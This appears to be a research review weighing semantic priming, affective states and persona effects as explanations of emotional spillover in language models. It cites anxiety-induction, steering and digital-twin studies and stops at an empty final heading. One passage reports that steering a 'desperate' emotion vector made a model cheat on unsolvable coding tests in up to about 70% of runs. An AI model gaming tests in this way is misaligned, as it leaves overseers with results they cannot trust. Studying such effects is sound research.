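# Semantic priming or affective state: explaining emotional spillover between tasks in language models

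## What is in dispute when an induced emotion changes a later task?

Emotional spillover in a language model is a change in its performance on a task caused by earlier, unrelated emotional material. A language model is a program that continues text one small piece at a time. Chat systems such as ChatGPT and Claude are language models trained further to answer as an assistant. Researchers study spillover with designs borrowed from psychology. They start with an emotion induction (a procedure meant to produce an emotion), then set an unrelated task and compare the results with runs that started from neutral material. *Can Activation Steering Substitute for Prompt-Based Affective Priming in LLM Digital Twins?* (2026), for instance, uses a request for an account of a moment of sincere gratitude as the emotional prompt and a request for a morning routine as the neutral one.

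In *Sparks of Rationality*, Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026) gave Qwen3-4B, a small open model, a long series of choices between a sure sum and a gamble, such as $5 for certain or a 10% chance of $100, which is worth $10 on average. Without emotional material, the model almost always chose the option with the higher average payoff. They also tested it after prompts built around emotions that had nothing to do with the money. After a fear prompt, the model hardly ever gambled, whatever the average payoff. After an anger prompt, it gambled even when the odds were against it.

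The prompts asked the model to simulate the feeling, so they do not quite test whether a frightening story changes the answer to an unrelated question. *Can Induced Emotion Bias LLM Behaviors in Sequential Decision Making?* (Ho, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) came closer to that test. The models wrote a short scene meant to arouse an emotion without naming it. With the scene still in the conversation, they then played a card game in which the player has to learn which decks lose money over time. Emotion made no significant difference to play on average, although anger made some models less sensitive to penalties. The two tasks differ in more than the prompt, so the comparison is loose, but an effect that is very large in one setup and mostly absent in another leaves it unclear what is affecting the later task.

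### Three explanations

Semantic priming is the simplest candidate explanation. In a model, it means that words and ideas related in meaning to earlier text become more probable. The frightening text makes concepts such as danger, loss and safety more likely to appear when the model reasons about the gamble, which makes it more likely to choose the safe option. Emotion plays no special part in this. Gonen, Blevins and colleagues (2024), in *Does Liking Yellow Imply Driving a School Bus?*, documented the same kind of shift without emotion. Given "He likes yellow. He works as a", GPT-4o continued with "school bus driver". They compared 109 such prompts with matched prompts that lacked the irrelevant detail, and counted how often the continuation was closer in meaning to the detail when the prompt included it. A score of 50% would mean no effect. All 13 models scored between 61% and 86%, depending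 on the model and the measure of similarity. Priming can also persist through intervening text. In *Do large language models resemble humans in language use?* (2023), ChatGPT and another chat model, Vicuna, went through a list of 44 sentences and then gave an associated word for each of 39 ambiguous words. They more often gave a job-related word for "post" if a sentence in the list had used it in that sense. These are all open-ended completions, though, where nothing else determines the answer. It is less clear that priming alone could override a comparison of payoffs that the model otherwise gets right.

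The affective-state explanation adds a step between the text and the answer. The frightening text puts the model in a general negative condition, which changes how it handles whatever comes next, such as how heavily it weighs a loss or how soon it gives up on a hard problem. The story's vocabulary matters only because it produces this condition. Ho and colleagues state explicitly that their design requires a model to maintain an emotion status rather than merely memorize an emotion label. To check this, they had six models rate the scenes they had written for pleasantness and arousal, and the ratings for anger, anxiety, sadness and happiness fell in roughly the same regions as human ratings. But a model with no such status could pass this check by reading the scene correctly, just as a cheerful reader can tell that a poem is sad. *Assessing and alleviating state anxiety in large language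 models*, by Ben-Zion, Witte and colleagues, reports that traumatic narratives raised GPT-4's self-reported anxiety, but this finding has the same problem because all three explanations predict it.

Persona consistency is a model's tendency to continue as the character that its context implies. Developers first train a model to predict human writing, in which a narrator who is terrified on one page tends to act terrified on the next. They then train it to play one character, the assistant. Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026) compares the result to a method actor, whose beliefs about what the character feels shape the performance. On this explanation, an emotional prompt changes the character the model plays. The model infers that the speaker is frightened, predicts what such a person would do when offered a gamble, and produces that. The written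 reasoning in the gambling study fits this well. In Tak and colleagues' example, the model works out that the gamble has the higher expected value, then declines it because the user wants it to show fear. They call this "thinking about emotion", in contrast to "emotional thinking".

### What a model keeps of earlier text

A language model divides text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. At each position it computes a probability for every possible next token given all the tokens so far, $P(x_{t+1} \mid x_1, \dots, x_t)$. To write, it picks a token according to these probabilities, appends it and repeats. Its context window is the stretch of text it can take into account. In these experiments the model's trained parameters stay fixed throughout a conversation, so any difference between a model that has just processed a frightening story and one that has not must lie in the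 context window or in what the model has computed from it.

Those results take the form of internal activations. A transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, represents each token as a long list of numbers and passes the list through a stack of layers, each of which adds something to it. Researchers refer to this running list as the residual stream. Earlier tokens get in through attention. For every earlier token $s$, a layer computes a key $k_s$ and a value $v_s$. The current token $t$ produces a query $q_t$, and attention returns a weighted sum of the values:

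$$\sum_{s \le t} a_{ts} v_s, \qquad a_{ts} \propto \exp\left(q_t \cdot k_s / \sqrt{d}\right)$$

Here $d$ is the length of a key and the weights $a_{ts}$ sum to one. The more closely a query matches a key, the more the earlier token contributes. Keys and values do not change once the model has computed them, so the software stores them for reuse in what is called the KV cache. When the model writes its answer, it uses these stored keys and values rather than the words of the story themselves. This matters a great deal for the dispute, because the keys and values were computed in the context of the surrounding story and may hold more information than the words do on their own.

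Researchers can also change activations directly, a technique called steering. Berg and Kaiser (2026) use a typical method in *Language Models Act on Hidden Valence*. They ran short passages describing good states (contentment, relief) and bad ones (dread, frustration) through a model, averaged the activations for each group, and subtracted the bad average from the good one. They then removed the main directions along which neutral passages also vary. The resulting vector $v$ points from bad to good. Steering adds a multiple of it to the residual stream at a chosen layer, $r \rightarrow r + \alpha v$, while the model processes chosen tokens. A negative $\alpha$ steers toward bad states.

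Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, built such vectors for 171 emotion words in Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. They then gave the model coding tasks whose tests no legitimate solution could pass. The rate of cheating rose from about 5% at the most negative setting of the "desperate" vector to about 70% at the most positive, and some of the cheating transcripts contained no visibly emotional language. An internal pattern tied to an emotion can therefore change a model's behavior on a task with little sign of it in the text. Because the researchers added the vector themselves, the experiment doesn't show whether reading a sad or frightening story leaves such a pattern in place when an unrelated task begins.

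### Why the problem is sharper than in people

A psychologist shows a volunteer a frightening film, then turns it off before the next task. Any effect the film has on that task comes through something that remains in the person, whether a mood, a memory or an active idea. A language model usually gets an emotional story and the later task in one context window, so every token of its answer can attend to every token of the story, as if the film were still playing while the volunteer did the next task.

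Emotional text earlier in the context should shift a model's behavior on a later task somewhat, even if the model has no affective state. A model trained to predict text uses everything earlier as evidence about what comes next, and in human writing, a passage full of dread does make a cautious choice more likely a page later. Spillover alone is therefore weak evidence for an affective state, even when the effect is large.

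Measuring a model's internal activity gives limited help in settling this dispute. Sofroniew and colleagues compared two prompts in which a user says that a ten-year marriage has been "hard" or "good" lately, then describes an anniversary party in identical words. In the late layers, the emotional context changed activity along the "happy" vector throughout the identical passage, and the difference was pronounced just before the reply. But the state of the marriage is relevant to advice about the party, so this is ordinary comprehension, not spillover. The measurement would also look the same whether the model maintained an emotional state or used attention to look up "hard" again at each step.

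### What would count as an affective state

An affective state, in the functional sense, is a general condition with positive or negative value that influences many kinds of processing, including in tasks unrelated to its cause. This definition leaves open whether the model feels anything. It suggests testing whether the effects appear across many tasks, occur even when the tasks share no content, and persist.

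Breadth means that one induction should shift gambles, moral judgments and effort on a coding problem, each in a direction that makes sense for the emotion. Independence means that the shift should survive when the story and the task share no words or themes. The gambling case is a poor test of independence because fear and risk are close in meaning. Finding an active emotion vector would not distinguish the two explanations either, because Sofroniew and colleagues found that their "sad" vector directly raises the probability of "grief", "tears" and "lonely", as semantic priming predicts.

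Persistence in a transformer could mean that an emotional pattern stays active at every token, as a mood seems to in people, or that emotional text keeps influencing later tasks. Sofroniew and colleagues looked for the first kind and did not find it. Their vectors mostly track the emotion that is operative in the current or upcoming phrase. They also trained a classifier to detect a speaker's emotion even when the speaker never expresses it. On held-out dialogues, its accuracy ranged from 39% to 83% depending on the type of dialogue, against 7% by chance. But the passages in natural documents that activated it most had little discernible emotional content, so they suspected that it had learned quirks of the training data. A lasting state, if there is one, would then be encoded in a form that such probes miss, or held implicitly in the keys and values, from which attention could retrieve it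 when needed. They warn that continuous activity may be the wrong criterion for a transformer. It is more reasonable to require that the stored results of the emotional text keep affecting later tasks in a way that the visible words do not fully account for.

All this distinguishes an affective state from semantic priming better than it distinguishes one from a persona. A consistently frightened character would also be cautious with money, pessimistic in forecasts and curt with strangers, whatever words the tasks used.

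### Contributions, and why they matter

The explanations can also be true together. Sofroniew and colleagues see emotion representations as part of how a model represents characters, which it learns to do by predicting human text. When a model plays a frightened character, it may therefore activate a pattern that behaves somewhat like an affective state and makes fearful words more probable. They reject calling these emotions "just" character simulation, arguing that the model does all of its work as an assistant by enacting a character.

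The useful question is how much each route contributes. For a choice between a gamble and a sure sum, one can measure the log-probability of the gamble minus that of the sure sum, a margin of the type that Berg and Kaiser use. Spillover can then be defined as the margin after emotional text minus the margin after neutral text. An experiment can block one route at a time, for example by removing shared themes or holding the visible words fixed, and measure how much spillover remains. The contributions need not add up to the total, because the routes may reinforce each other.

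The answer affects what we should attribute to models. Sofroniew and colleagues define "functional emotions" as patterns of expression and behavior that are modeled on those of emotional humans and caused by abstract representations of emotion concepts. This definition doesn't require a lasting condition, so a model could have functional emotions without having an affective state that carries over from one task to the next. If priming explains most of the spillover, then calling a model "anxious" after it reads a traumatic story mistakes an effect of related content for an affective state.

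Which explanation is right also affects when to expect trouble. Suppose a user describes a bereavement and then asks for a review of some code. Priming gives little reason to expect a worse review, since the topics barely overlap. A persona effect should depend on whether the conversation has drawn the model out of its assistant role, while an affective state could degrade the review regardless. The broad evidence so far suggests that large effects are uncommon. In *Do Emotions in Prompts Matter?* (2026), six emotional prefixes rarely changed accuracy much across six benchmarks and three models, and strengthening the wording from slight to extreme produced only a mild downward trend. This counts against the idea that a short emotional passage reliably creates a strong, general state. It counts less against smaller or more selective effects, because emotion can more easily influence a choice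 between a gamble and a sure $5 than the answer to a benchmark question with one right answer.

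## What did the anxiety and relaxation studies on GPT models show?

The claim that emotional text can make a language model anxious comes mainly from two experiments on OpenAI's GPT models, by teams with three members in common. One tested whether anxious text changes a model's answers to an anxiety questionnaire and its behavior on other tasks. The other used trauma stories and relaxation exercises, but measured only the questionnaire answers.

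### Anxious texts and GPT-3.5

In *Inducing anxiety in large language models increases exploration and bias*, Coda-Forno, Witte and colleagues (2023) first gave the State-Trait Inventory for Cognitive and Somatic Anxiety (STICSA) to text-davinci-003, a model from the GPT-3.5 family. The model rated 21 statements, such as "I feel agonized over my problems", on a four-point scale from "almost never" to "almost always". Its average rating was 2.20, somewhat above the 1.98 average of 300 people recruited online.

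For the emotion induction, the model wrote about 100 words on something that made it feel sad and anxious, something that made it feel happy and relaxed, or a fact it knew. The researchers kept three texts of each kind and put one of them, along with the request that had produced it, before every questionnaire item. The average score was 2.53 after anxious texts, 2.03 after neutral ones and 1.77 after happy ones. It was 2.20 with no text, so even the neutral texts lowered the model's average score.

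The model then played a two-armed bandit, a game with two slot machines whose average payouts the player doesn't know. Each game lasted ten choices, and the model played 200 games after each of the nine texts. A good player has to balance exploitation (using the machine that seems to pay better) against exploration (trying the other one to learn more about it). To separate the two, the researchers fitted the choices to the equation

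$$P(\text{machine 1}) = \Phi\left(w_1 V + w_2 \frac{V}{TU} + w_3 RU\right)$$

$V$ is the estimated difference in value between the machines, $TU$ is the player's total uncertainty about both, $RU$ is how much more uncertain the player is about the first machine than the second, and $\Phi$ converts the sum into a probability. The weight $w_1$ measures exploitation. The weight $w_2$ measures random exploration, in which choices become more random as total uncertainty grows, and $w_3$ measures directed exploration, a preference for the machine the player knows less about.

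The model won the most after happy texts, and its winnings after anxious and neutral texts did not differ significantly. Compared with anxious texts, happy texts led to more exploitation, less random exploration and slightly less directed exploration. The title's claim about exploration rests on this comparison. The researchers did not compare strategies after anxious and neutral texts, so the results could equally mean that happy texts reduced exploration. The model also only partly resembled people. Fan and colleagues, whose task the researchers used, linked negative feelings in people to more random exploration, but bodily anxiety to less directed exploration. GPT-3.5 did more of both after anxious texts than after happy ones.

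The last task used questions that couldn't be answered from the text provided. In one scenario, a grandson and his grandfather are trying to book an Uber outside a Walmart, and the question is who was not comfortable using the phone. "The grandfather" counts as a biased answer because the text doesn't specify. Compared with neutral texts, anxious texts raised the odds of a biased answer by about 42% and happy texts by about 13%. Anxious texts produced more bias than happy ones in all five categories (age, gender, nationality, race and ethnicity, and socio-economic status). To check that the model hadn't just become worse at answering, the researchers looked only at scenarios that it got right when the text did specify the person, and the effect remained.

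They tried another 30 texts, graded from very happy to very anxious. The intended anxiety level correlated strongly with the questionnaire score (r = 0.78) but much less with bias (r = 0.35). The questionnaire score correlated with bias at r = 0.31. If each text counts as one data point, a correlation of 0.31 across 30 texts has a p-value of about .10. The paper reports .003, so the test presumably used more than one data point per text.

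Another problem is that the neutral texts were encyclopedic paragraphs, whereas the anxious and happy texts were first-person confessions. The right answer to every bias question is that the text doesn't give enough information, and a model that has just written a careful factual paragraph may be more inclined to notice this. Coda-Forno and colleagues themselves note that the neutral request may have set the model up for tasks that require knowledge. This would account for the increase in bias after happy texts, which is hard to explain by an anxious state.

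### What the revised version changed

A revised version of the paper appeared in 2024 as *Inducing anxiety in large language models can induce bias*. It dropped the slot machines and relied only on the questionnaire and the bias questions. It tested twelve models and kept the six that answered the questionnaire consistently enough. All six scored higher after anxious texts than after neutral ones. Without any induction, their scores were comparable to those of people, whereas the earlier version had found that GPT-3.5 scored higher than people.

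The bias result changed more. In the first version, anxious texts clearly produced more bias than neutral ones. In the revision, Coda-Forno and colleagues found that both raised bias by about the same amount. Texts that produced higher anxiety scores still led to slightly more biased answers, but not in GPT-4 or Claude-1, an early Anthropic model.

This considerably weakens the case for an affective state. If an anxious state were driving the bias, an anxious paragraph should increase it more than a neutral one of similar length. But most of the increase seems to come from putting any unrelated text before the question. The slope is still evidence that anxious content adds to the bias in some models, but the effect is much smaller than the first version suggested, and the two best-known chat models in the set showed no sign of it.

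### Trauma and relaxation in GPT-4

Ben-Zion and colleagues used a different questionnaire, the state scale of the State-Trait Anxiety Inventory (STAI). It has twenty statements about how a person feels right now, such as "I am tense" and "I am worried", each scored from 1 to 4, so totals run from 20 to 80. The researchers told GPT-4 to answer according to its "current state".

The researchers wrote five first-person trauma stories of about 300 words each, covering a car accident, an ambush, a natural disaster, an attack by a stranger and a military experience. They also wrote five relaxation exercises based on mindfulness training for veterans with post-traumatic stress disorder. GPT-4 got a trauma story before each item in one condition, and a trauma story followed by an exercise in another.

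| Text before each item | Average total | Lowest and highest average by text |
|---|---|---|
| None | 30.8 | |
| Trauma story | 67.8 | 61.6 (accident), 77.2 (military) |
| Trauma story, then relaxation exercise | 44.4 | 35.6 (exercise written for chatbots), 54.0 (winter scene) |

Ben-Zion and colleagues note that, in people, a total of up to 37 indicates little or no anxiety and 45 or more indicates high anxiety. The trauma stories therefore moved GPT-4 from the lowest band to well inside the highest, and the exercises reversed about 63% of the increase.

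Two control texts show that text length did not cause the changes in anxiety scores. A passage on two-chamber legislatures led to lower scores than any trauma story did, and an extract from a vacuum cleaner manual, placed after the trauma story, lowered the score less than any relaxation exercise did. But the control texts lack both emotional words and ideas and any power to upset or calm, so they can't show whether semantic priming or an affective state caused the changes.

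The design also does not test whether the effect of a story lasts. GPT-4 answered each of the twenty items in a separate request, with the full story immediately before it, so no answer could influence another and the model never had to carry an emotion through unrelated material. In *When Can an AI Agent Serve as a Model of Human Psychopathology?*, Schulz and Scheuber (2026) call this kind of effect an in-context state, meaning that it is present only while the text that induced it is in the context. They conclude that until better evidence exists, a treatment trial on a language model is best read as the model's forecast of how patients would respond.

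The most effective relaxation exercise was a version that GPT-4 had written to suit chatbots. It may have worked partly by reminding the model that it is a chatbot, which would return it to its role as an assistant that ordinarily denies being tense. The study doesn't test this, but it follows naturally from the persona explanation.

### How the items overlap with the stories

The overlap between questionnaire and induction is clearest in the STICSA, which includes the statement "My palms feel clammy". When Coda-Forno and colleagues asked a model for something that made it feel anxious, one of its texts mentioned "a rapid heartbeat, sweaty palms, tension, and clamminess". With that text in the context, answering "almost never" would contradict what the model had just written, so it can score as more anxious just by staying consistent.

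Another STICSA item is "My breathing is fast and shallow", and another of the texts says "my breathing becomes quick and shallow". Two of the main words differ, but language models easily recognise paraphrases. Both texts also describe a body that the model does not have. The narrator is evidently a person, and the questionnaire items about palms and breathing are also written in the first person, so a raised score may mean only that the model kept answering as that narrator.

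The STAI items used with GPT-4 are less specific, but the same argument applies. Someone who has just described being ambushed will probably agree with "I am tense", so the story makes that answer more probable. According to *Impact of COVID-19 on Mental Health of Chinese Residents*, half of the items on the state scale are positive. One of them is "I feel calm", and agreeing with it lowers the total score. A relaxation exercise full of slow breathing and peaceful scenery makes agreement more likely. When the exercise follows a trauma story, the context contains both fear and calm, so priming predicts an intermediate score.

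The positive items rule out one simpler explanation, that GPT-4 responded to emotional text by agreeing strongly with everything. A model that did this would score 4 on each of the ten negative items and 1 on each of the ten positive ones, for a total of 50. After the military story, GPT-4 averaged 77.2, close to the maximum, which requires accepting nearly every statement of distress and rejecting nearly every statement of calm. Its answers therefore fit the meaning of the story and the items. Word matching alone would not produce this pattern, but reading the story correctly would be enough.

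Schulz and Scheuber likewise point out that the training text includes clinical textbooks, questionnaires and first-person reports, and describes how people answer an anxiety questionnaire after a trauma and after relaxation. A model can therefore extrapolate both the rise and the fall in anxiety scores from this text. They reviewed 43 studies that apply psychiatric terms to machines or induce comparable states in them, and none ruled out this possibility.

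They propose having other models predict the experiment's result, once for a person who has read the induction text and once for a model that has. If those models predict the difference the experiment found, we can't tell from the finding whether the tested model was in an affective state or just continuing the text. The trauma result looks vulnerable to this objection, since almost any reader could predict that an account of an ambush would raise the anxiety score and a breathing exercise would lower it.

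### Whether a human scale measures anxiety in a model

Psychologists trust anxiety questionnaires because people's scores agree with other evidence, such as clinical diagnoses, behavior and bodily signs. Nobody has established such links for language models, so a model's score only summarizes its answers until someone shows what it predicts. Schulz and Scheuber describe an audit of 25 studies that gave psychological tests to language models. Most of the studies checked neither whether the test works the same way in the model as in people nor whether it was in the training text.

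The form of the STICSA used with GPT-3.5 measures trait anxiety, the stable part of anxiety that differs from person to person, so its answer options are about how often something happens. Spending a minute writing about public speaking should not much change how often a person generally feels agonized over their problems. The model's average, however, was half a point higher on a four-point scale than it was with neutral text. This suggests that the answers reflect the recent text rather than a stable trait, though they may reflect other things too.

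Consistency checks were mixed. Because language models are sensitive to the order of answer options, Coda-Forno and colleagues tried every order and compared random halves of the results. Scores for individual items correlated at 0.81 between halves. When they reworded the items, the correlation fell to 0.52, so the two versions shared only about a quarter of their variation across items. The overall average barely moved, partly because differences on individual items cancelled out.

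How researchers present the items also matters. Salecha and colleagues varied how many personality questionnaire items models saw at once in *Large Language Models Show Human-like Social Desirability Biases in Survey Responses* (2024). When models saw more items, their answers shifted towards socially desirable traits, such as lower neuroticism, apparently because they could infer that their personality was being assessed. GPT-4's answers shifted by 1.2 human standard deviations, and the effect persisted when the questions were shuffled or reworded. Both anxiety studies gave one item at a time, which should reduce this bias. Still, a score that can shift by more than a standard deviation depending on how many items are shown at once is hard to interpret as a measure of an internal condition. GPT-4's low baseline anxiety score of 30.8 may partly reflect how its developers trained it to answer.

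Anxiety scales also seem to be among the less stable questionnaires. In *Is your LLM an Agressive Narcissist with Depression?*, Fedorinina, Fattakhova and colleagues (2026) gave eleven questionnaires in Russian to 22 recent models, without any emotion induction, and repeated each one at several randomness settings. Personality scores barely changed between runs, while anxiety and depression scores varied the most. Some of this difference comes from the measure of variation, which divides by the average score and so exaggerates variation when the average is low. Random variation cannot explain GPT-4's rise of 37 points, since its baseline totals had a standard deviation of only about 4. Random variation is a bigger concern for small effects, such as the slope in the revised version of the bias study.

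A more direct way to test self-report is to change a model's internal activity and see whether its answers change too. *All Quiet on the Neural Front* (2026) did this with states such as pain and fear in versions of Llama and Qwen, two families of open models, with 7 to 8 billion parameters. Each model reported what it noticed, once with the state re-applied and once from the text alone. The two reports fell into the same category in 99.7% of trials for Llama and 100% for Qwen. In one setting, Llama detected a change slightly more often with the state present, in 8 of 120 trials. The models were small, the states artificial and the questions specially written, so the result may not hold for GPT-4. Still, these self-reports followed the text almost completely, and a known internal state made little difference. A model of this kind could therefore also be in a state that its questionnaire answers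 do not reveal.

### What the researchers claim

Ben-Zion and colleagues say that they use "state anxiety" metaphorically to describe answers on scales designed for people, and that language models can't experience emotions in a human way. They call their main measure "inherently human-centric" and warn that it may not apply well to models. They tested only one model and did not measure its performance on any later task. They list the wording and length of the texts as possible influences on the result.

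Their conclusions are less careful. They write that GPT-4 is "negatively affected by emotional text", leading to changes in its anxiety state, and they recommend adding relaxation texts to conversations to reduce "associated biases". This recommendation relies on the first version of the study by Coda-Forno and colleagues, because their own experiment did not measure GPT-4's biases. In the revised version of that study, GPT-4 was one of the models whose bias did not rise with the anxiety score. An announcement from the University of Zurich went further, referring to the "emotional stability" of AI systems and to automated "therapeutic interventions" for them, though it also noted that the effect on performance remains to be seen.

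### Effects outside the questionnaire

Someone who favors the affective-state explanation can accept all these criticisms of the questionnaire and point to the other tasks. A frightening story leads naturally to agreement with "I am tense", but not to a particular choice between slot machines or a guess about who can't use a phone. If one induction changes self-reports, exploration and social judgments together, a single affective state seems a simpler explanation than a separate verbal association for each task.

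The first version of the study by Coda-Forno and colleagues seemed to provide the right kind of evidence, but that evidence has not held up well. The exploration result never distinguished anxiety from happiness, and most of the bias result also appeared after neutral text. The bias questions are also closer to the induction texts than they appear. One of the anxious texts says that in new places "it takes me longer to become comfortable", and the example question asks who was not comfortable using the phone. A context about people who feel uneasy and incapable may make the model more likely to name such a person when it should decline to answer. We don't know whether this happened, because the researchers did not vary how closely the questions resembled the texts.

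A 2025 follow-up by Ben-Zion and others, *Inducing State Anxiety in LLM Agents Reproduces Human-Like Biases in Consumer Decision-Making*, offers better evidence. Three newer models (ChatGPT-5, Gemini 2.5 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet) shopped for groceries on a budget of $24, $54 or $108, before and after trauma narratives. Across 2,250 runs, the baskets became less healthy after the narratives in every model and at every budget. Their health scores fell by 0.08 to 0.13, with standardized effects (Cohen's d) of 1.07 to 2.05.

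It is misleading to judge these effects by human standards, under which they would be enormous. Cohen's d divides the average change by the spread of the scores. In a human study that spread includes the differences between shoppers, whereas repeated runs of one model tend to be similar, so a modest change can produce a large d.

The shopping task is a better test than the questionnaire because a car accident and a shopping list have few words in common. Priming would need a longer chain of associations to explain the result, perhaps from distress to comfort to sweets. The persona explanation doesn't need this chain, since upset people in human writing often eat badly. The researchers call the effect a "human-like" bias, which fits the persona explanation as well as it fits an affective state. Given the revised bias results, a neutral story of the same length would also be needed to tell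 how much of the change came from the trauma.

### What newer models do

The original models are now several generations old, and the evidence on their successors is patchy, but the questionnaire pattern seems to reappear. In a 2026 study described by Schulz and Scheuber, Wekenborg and colleagues used written scenarios to induce sadness, anxiety and other states in several language models, then asked the models to rate the intensity of each state. A mindfulness exercise lowered the ratings, as the relaxation texts had in GPT-4. Wekenborg and colleagues concede that the models might be following expected narratives.

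Current models also score as anxious without an anxiety-inducing prompt. Fedorinina and colleagues found high neuroticism in almost all the models they tested. Some models refused to complete the questionnaires, and gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, did so on safety grounds. Refusals complicate comparisons across model generations, because a change in score may reflect a change in what developers train a model to say about itself.

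Results for other behavior are mixed. Unlike the shopping study, the card-game study by Ho and colleagues found no average effect of emotion. *The Effect of Emotional Context on Large Language Models' Endorsement* (2026) reports that six commercial models endorsed premature decisions more strongly after a distressed context than after a neutral one. Across 324 conversations, the average endorsement score was 31.5 after distress and 18.6 after neutral context, a difference of about half a standard deviation. But giving advice on a decision is different from doing an unrelated task. If the person deciding is the one in distress, a model may endorse the decision to be supportive, which requires no lasting change in the model and would not count as spillover.

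## Does induced emotion change tasks that share none of its content?

An anxiety questionnaire given straight after a trauma story can't distinguish priming from an affective state, because the story and the questionnaire items overlap too much in meaning. One way to separate the two is to vary how closely the later task resembles the induction. Semantic priming works through relations in meaning, so its effect should fade as those relations weaken. An affective state is general by definition, so it should still have some effect on a task unrelated to its cause.

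Suppose we could rate the similarity $s$ between an induction and a later task from 0 (nothing in common) to 1 (the same topic and words). The simplest model of the spillover $E$ is then

$$E(s) = a + bs$$

If priming is the whole explanation, $a$ is zero and the effect disappears as similarity approaches zero. An affective state would make $a$ differ from zero. It could also produce a slope, since a grateful person will probably feel warmer towards others before they change their mind about trade policy. A steep slope is therefore weak evidence against a state, and it matters more whether any effect remains when similarity is close to zero. A persona could also leave an effect there, so this is mostly a test of priming.

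Researchers use measures at three rough levels of similarity to the induced emotion. Manipulation checks cover the emotion itself, proximal measures cover closely related feelings, and distal measures cover attitudes or preferences more loosely connected to it.

### Gratitude and lack of control in people and their twins

The most direct comparison comes from research on digital twins, which are language models that receive a real person's survey answers and answer new questions as that person. *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (Peng, Gui and colleagues, 2025) reports 19 studies of people and their twins, covering 164 outcomes. Each twin had its person's answers to more than 500 earlier questions. The twins were still poor copies of individuals. Their answers correlated with those of their human counterparts at only about 0.20, and they were no more accurate than twins given only basic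 demographic facts. They are more useful here because researchers can give a model and a group of people the same emotion induction.

One of the 19 studies tested this with 1,000 people and their GPT-4.1 twins. In the gratitude half, respondents wrote about either a time they felt sincerely grateful or their morning routine. They then rated how grateful, thankful and appreciative they felt, as a manipulation check. The proximal measure was elevation, with items such as feeling uplifted and wanting to become a better person. The distal measure was concern and compassion for people harmed by tariffs.

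In the other half, respondents described either an incident in which they had no control or one in which they did. For the manipulation check, they reported whether they felt in control of their lives. The proximal measure was fatigue, and the distal measure was desire for predictability, with items such as "I dislike unpredictable situations".

In *Can Activation Steering Substitute for Prompt-Based Affective Priming in LLM Digital Twins?*, Junyi Fan repeated both halves with the small model Llama-3.1-8B and 100 of the personas. Every persona went through every condition, but each person in the original study went through only one. The table shows the average effect of the emotional writing on 7-point scales.

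| Measure | People | GPT-4.1 twins | Llama twins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gratitude (check) | 0.81 | 1.33 | 1.10 |
| Elevation (proximal) | 0.79 | 0.77 | 0.58 |
| Concern about tariffs (distal) | −0.01 | 0.24 | 0.02 |
| Loss of control (check) | 0.31 | 1.00 | 0.63 |
| Fatigue (proximal) | 0.18 | 0.88 | 0.43 |
| Desire for predictability (distal) | 0.25 | 0.05 | 0.13 |

Both sets of twins show the gradient that priming predicts. In Llama, the effects were statistically clear on the checks and the proximal measures but not reliable on either distal measure (p = .77 for concern and .21 for predictability). Both sets of twins also reacted more strongly than people on the manipulation checks, where the wording overlaps most with the prompts. For example, the gratitude prompt and the first item of the check both contain the word "grateful".

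The fatigue result is weaker evidence of spillover than it looks, because most of the items are about the writing task itself, such as whether recalling the event was pleasant or discouraging. Describing an incident in which you were helpless is less pleasant than describing one in which you were in charge, so a higher fatigue score may simply reflect accurate answers about the story.

The distal results are also less informative than they look. On the tariff items, the Llama twins averaged 6.49 out of 7 after describing a morning routine, so gratitude could hardly raise the score. Predictability scores had more room to rise, but the estimated effect is imprecise. Fan's reported test statistic implies a 95% interval from about −0.06 to 0.28, which includes both zero and the 0.25 found in people.

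That human figure doesn't fit a simple gradient either, because people's desire for predictability shifted more than their fatigue did. With about 250 people per condition, a difference of 0.25 is nearly three standard errors if individual scores have a standard deviation of about one point, so it may well be real. If it is, the twins exaggerated the effects closest to the induction and missed or understated the one distant effect that people showed. We would expect roughly this pattern if the twins relied on related meaning and the induction affected people more generally. But this is one measure in one study, and the Llama data can't rule out an effect as large as the human one.

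### Leaving out the writing task

Fan also ran a condition in which the Llama twins answered the questions without writing anything first. The table gives the average scores, with the morning routine and the in-control incident in the comparison column.

| Measure | No writing | Comparison writing | Emotional writing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gratitude | 3.85 | 3.75 | 4.85 |
| Elevation | 3.51 | 3.12 | 3.70 |
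| Concern about tariffs | 6.07 | 6.49 | 6.51 |
| Sense of control | 4.25 | 4.53 | 3.90 |
| Fatigue | 2.65 | 2.21 | 2.64 |
| Desire for predictability | 5.29 | 5.38 | 5.50 |

Writing about the grateful memory raised gratitude ratings by a full point, and writing about the morning routine barely changed them, as expected of an emotion induction. Elevation scores also differed between the two tasks, but about two thirds of that gap came from the routine lowering the score. Compared with no writing, the grateful memory raised elevation by only 0.19, which was not reliable after correction for multiple tests.

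Fatigue was the same after a story about lacking control as after no story. By this comparison, the effect attributed to lacking control comes from describing an incident in which the twin was in control.

Writing about gratitude and writing about brushing one's teeth both raised concern for the victims of tariffs by more than 0.4 points, and the two increases differed by only about a twentieth of that amount. An attitude unrelated to the writing task did shift, but emotion accounted for almost none of the change. If the experiment had compared grateful writing only with no writing, the shift would have looked like an effect of gratitude.

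Removing the writing task also shortens the prompt, changes the format of the answer, and leaves the fatigue items referring to an event that the twin never described, so Fan doesn't attribute the score changes to the writing alone. The changes do show that ordinary features of the setup can shift scores as much as the emotional content does, or more.

In other conditions, Fan steered the model instead of having it write. Fan built the steering vector by contrasting the emotional texts with the comparison texts that people wrote in the original study. Adding the vector at four increasing strengths raised the gratitude score from 3.97 to 6.19, and a strength of about 2.7 matched the effect of the writing. Elevation rose even more from its unsteered score, reaching 6.01 at the strongest setting. Concern about tariffs rose by 0.18 to 0.53 points, but it didn't increase steadily with strength.

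Steering with the lack-of-control vector lowered the model's score for desire for predictability from 5.29 without steering to 4.75 at the strongest setting. Steering in the opposite direction, towards being in control, also lowered it, to 4.73. If the vector induced a general mood that ran from helpless to confident, we would expect steering towards lack of control to raise the score, as lacking control did in people, and the two directions should not both lower it. About a quarter of the model's answers were unusable at the strongest setting, so some of these shifts may have occurred because steering was starting to impair the model.

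The vectors don't isolate emotion. Fan found that a simple word-counting classifier could tell the grateful accounts from the morning routines every time, so a vector built from the difference between them must contain a good deal of topic and vocabulary. The twins were also instructed to answer as a particular person, so none of these results distinguishes an emotional state from the portrayal of one.

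### Emotional remarks before benchmark questions

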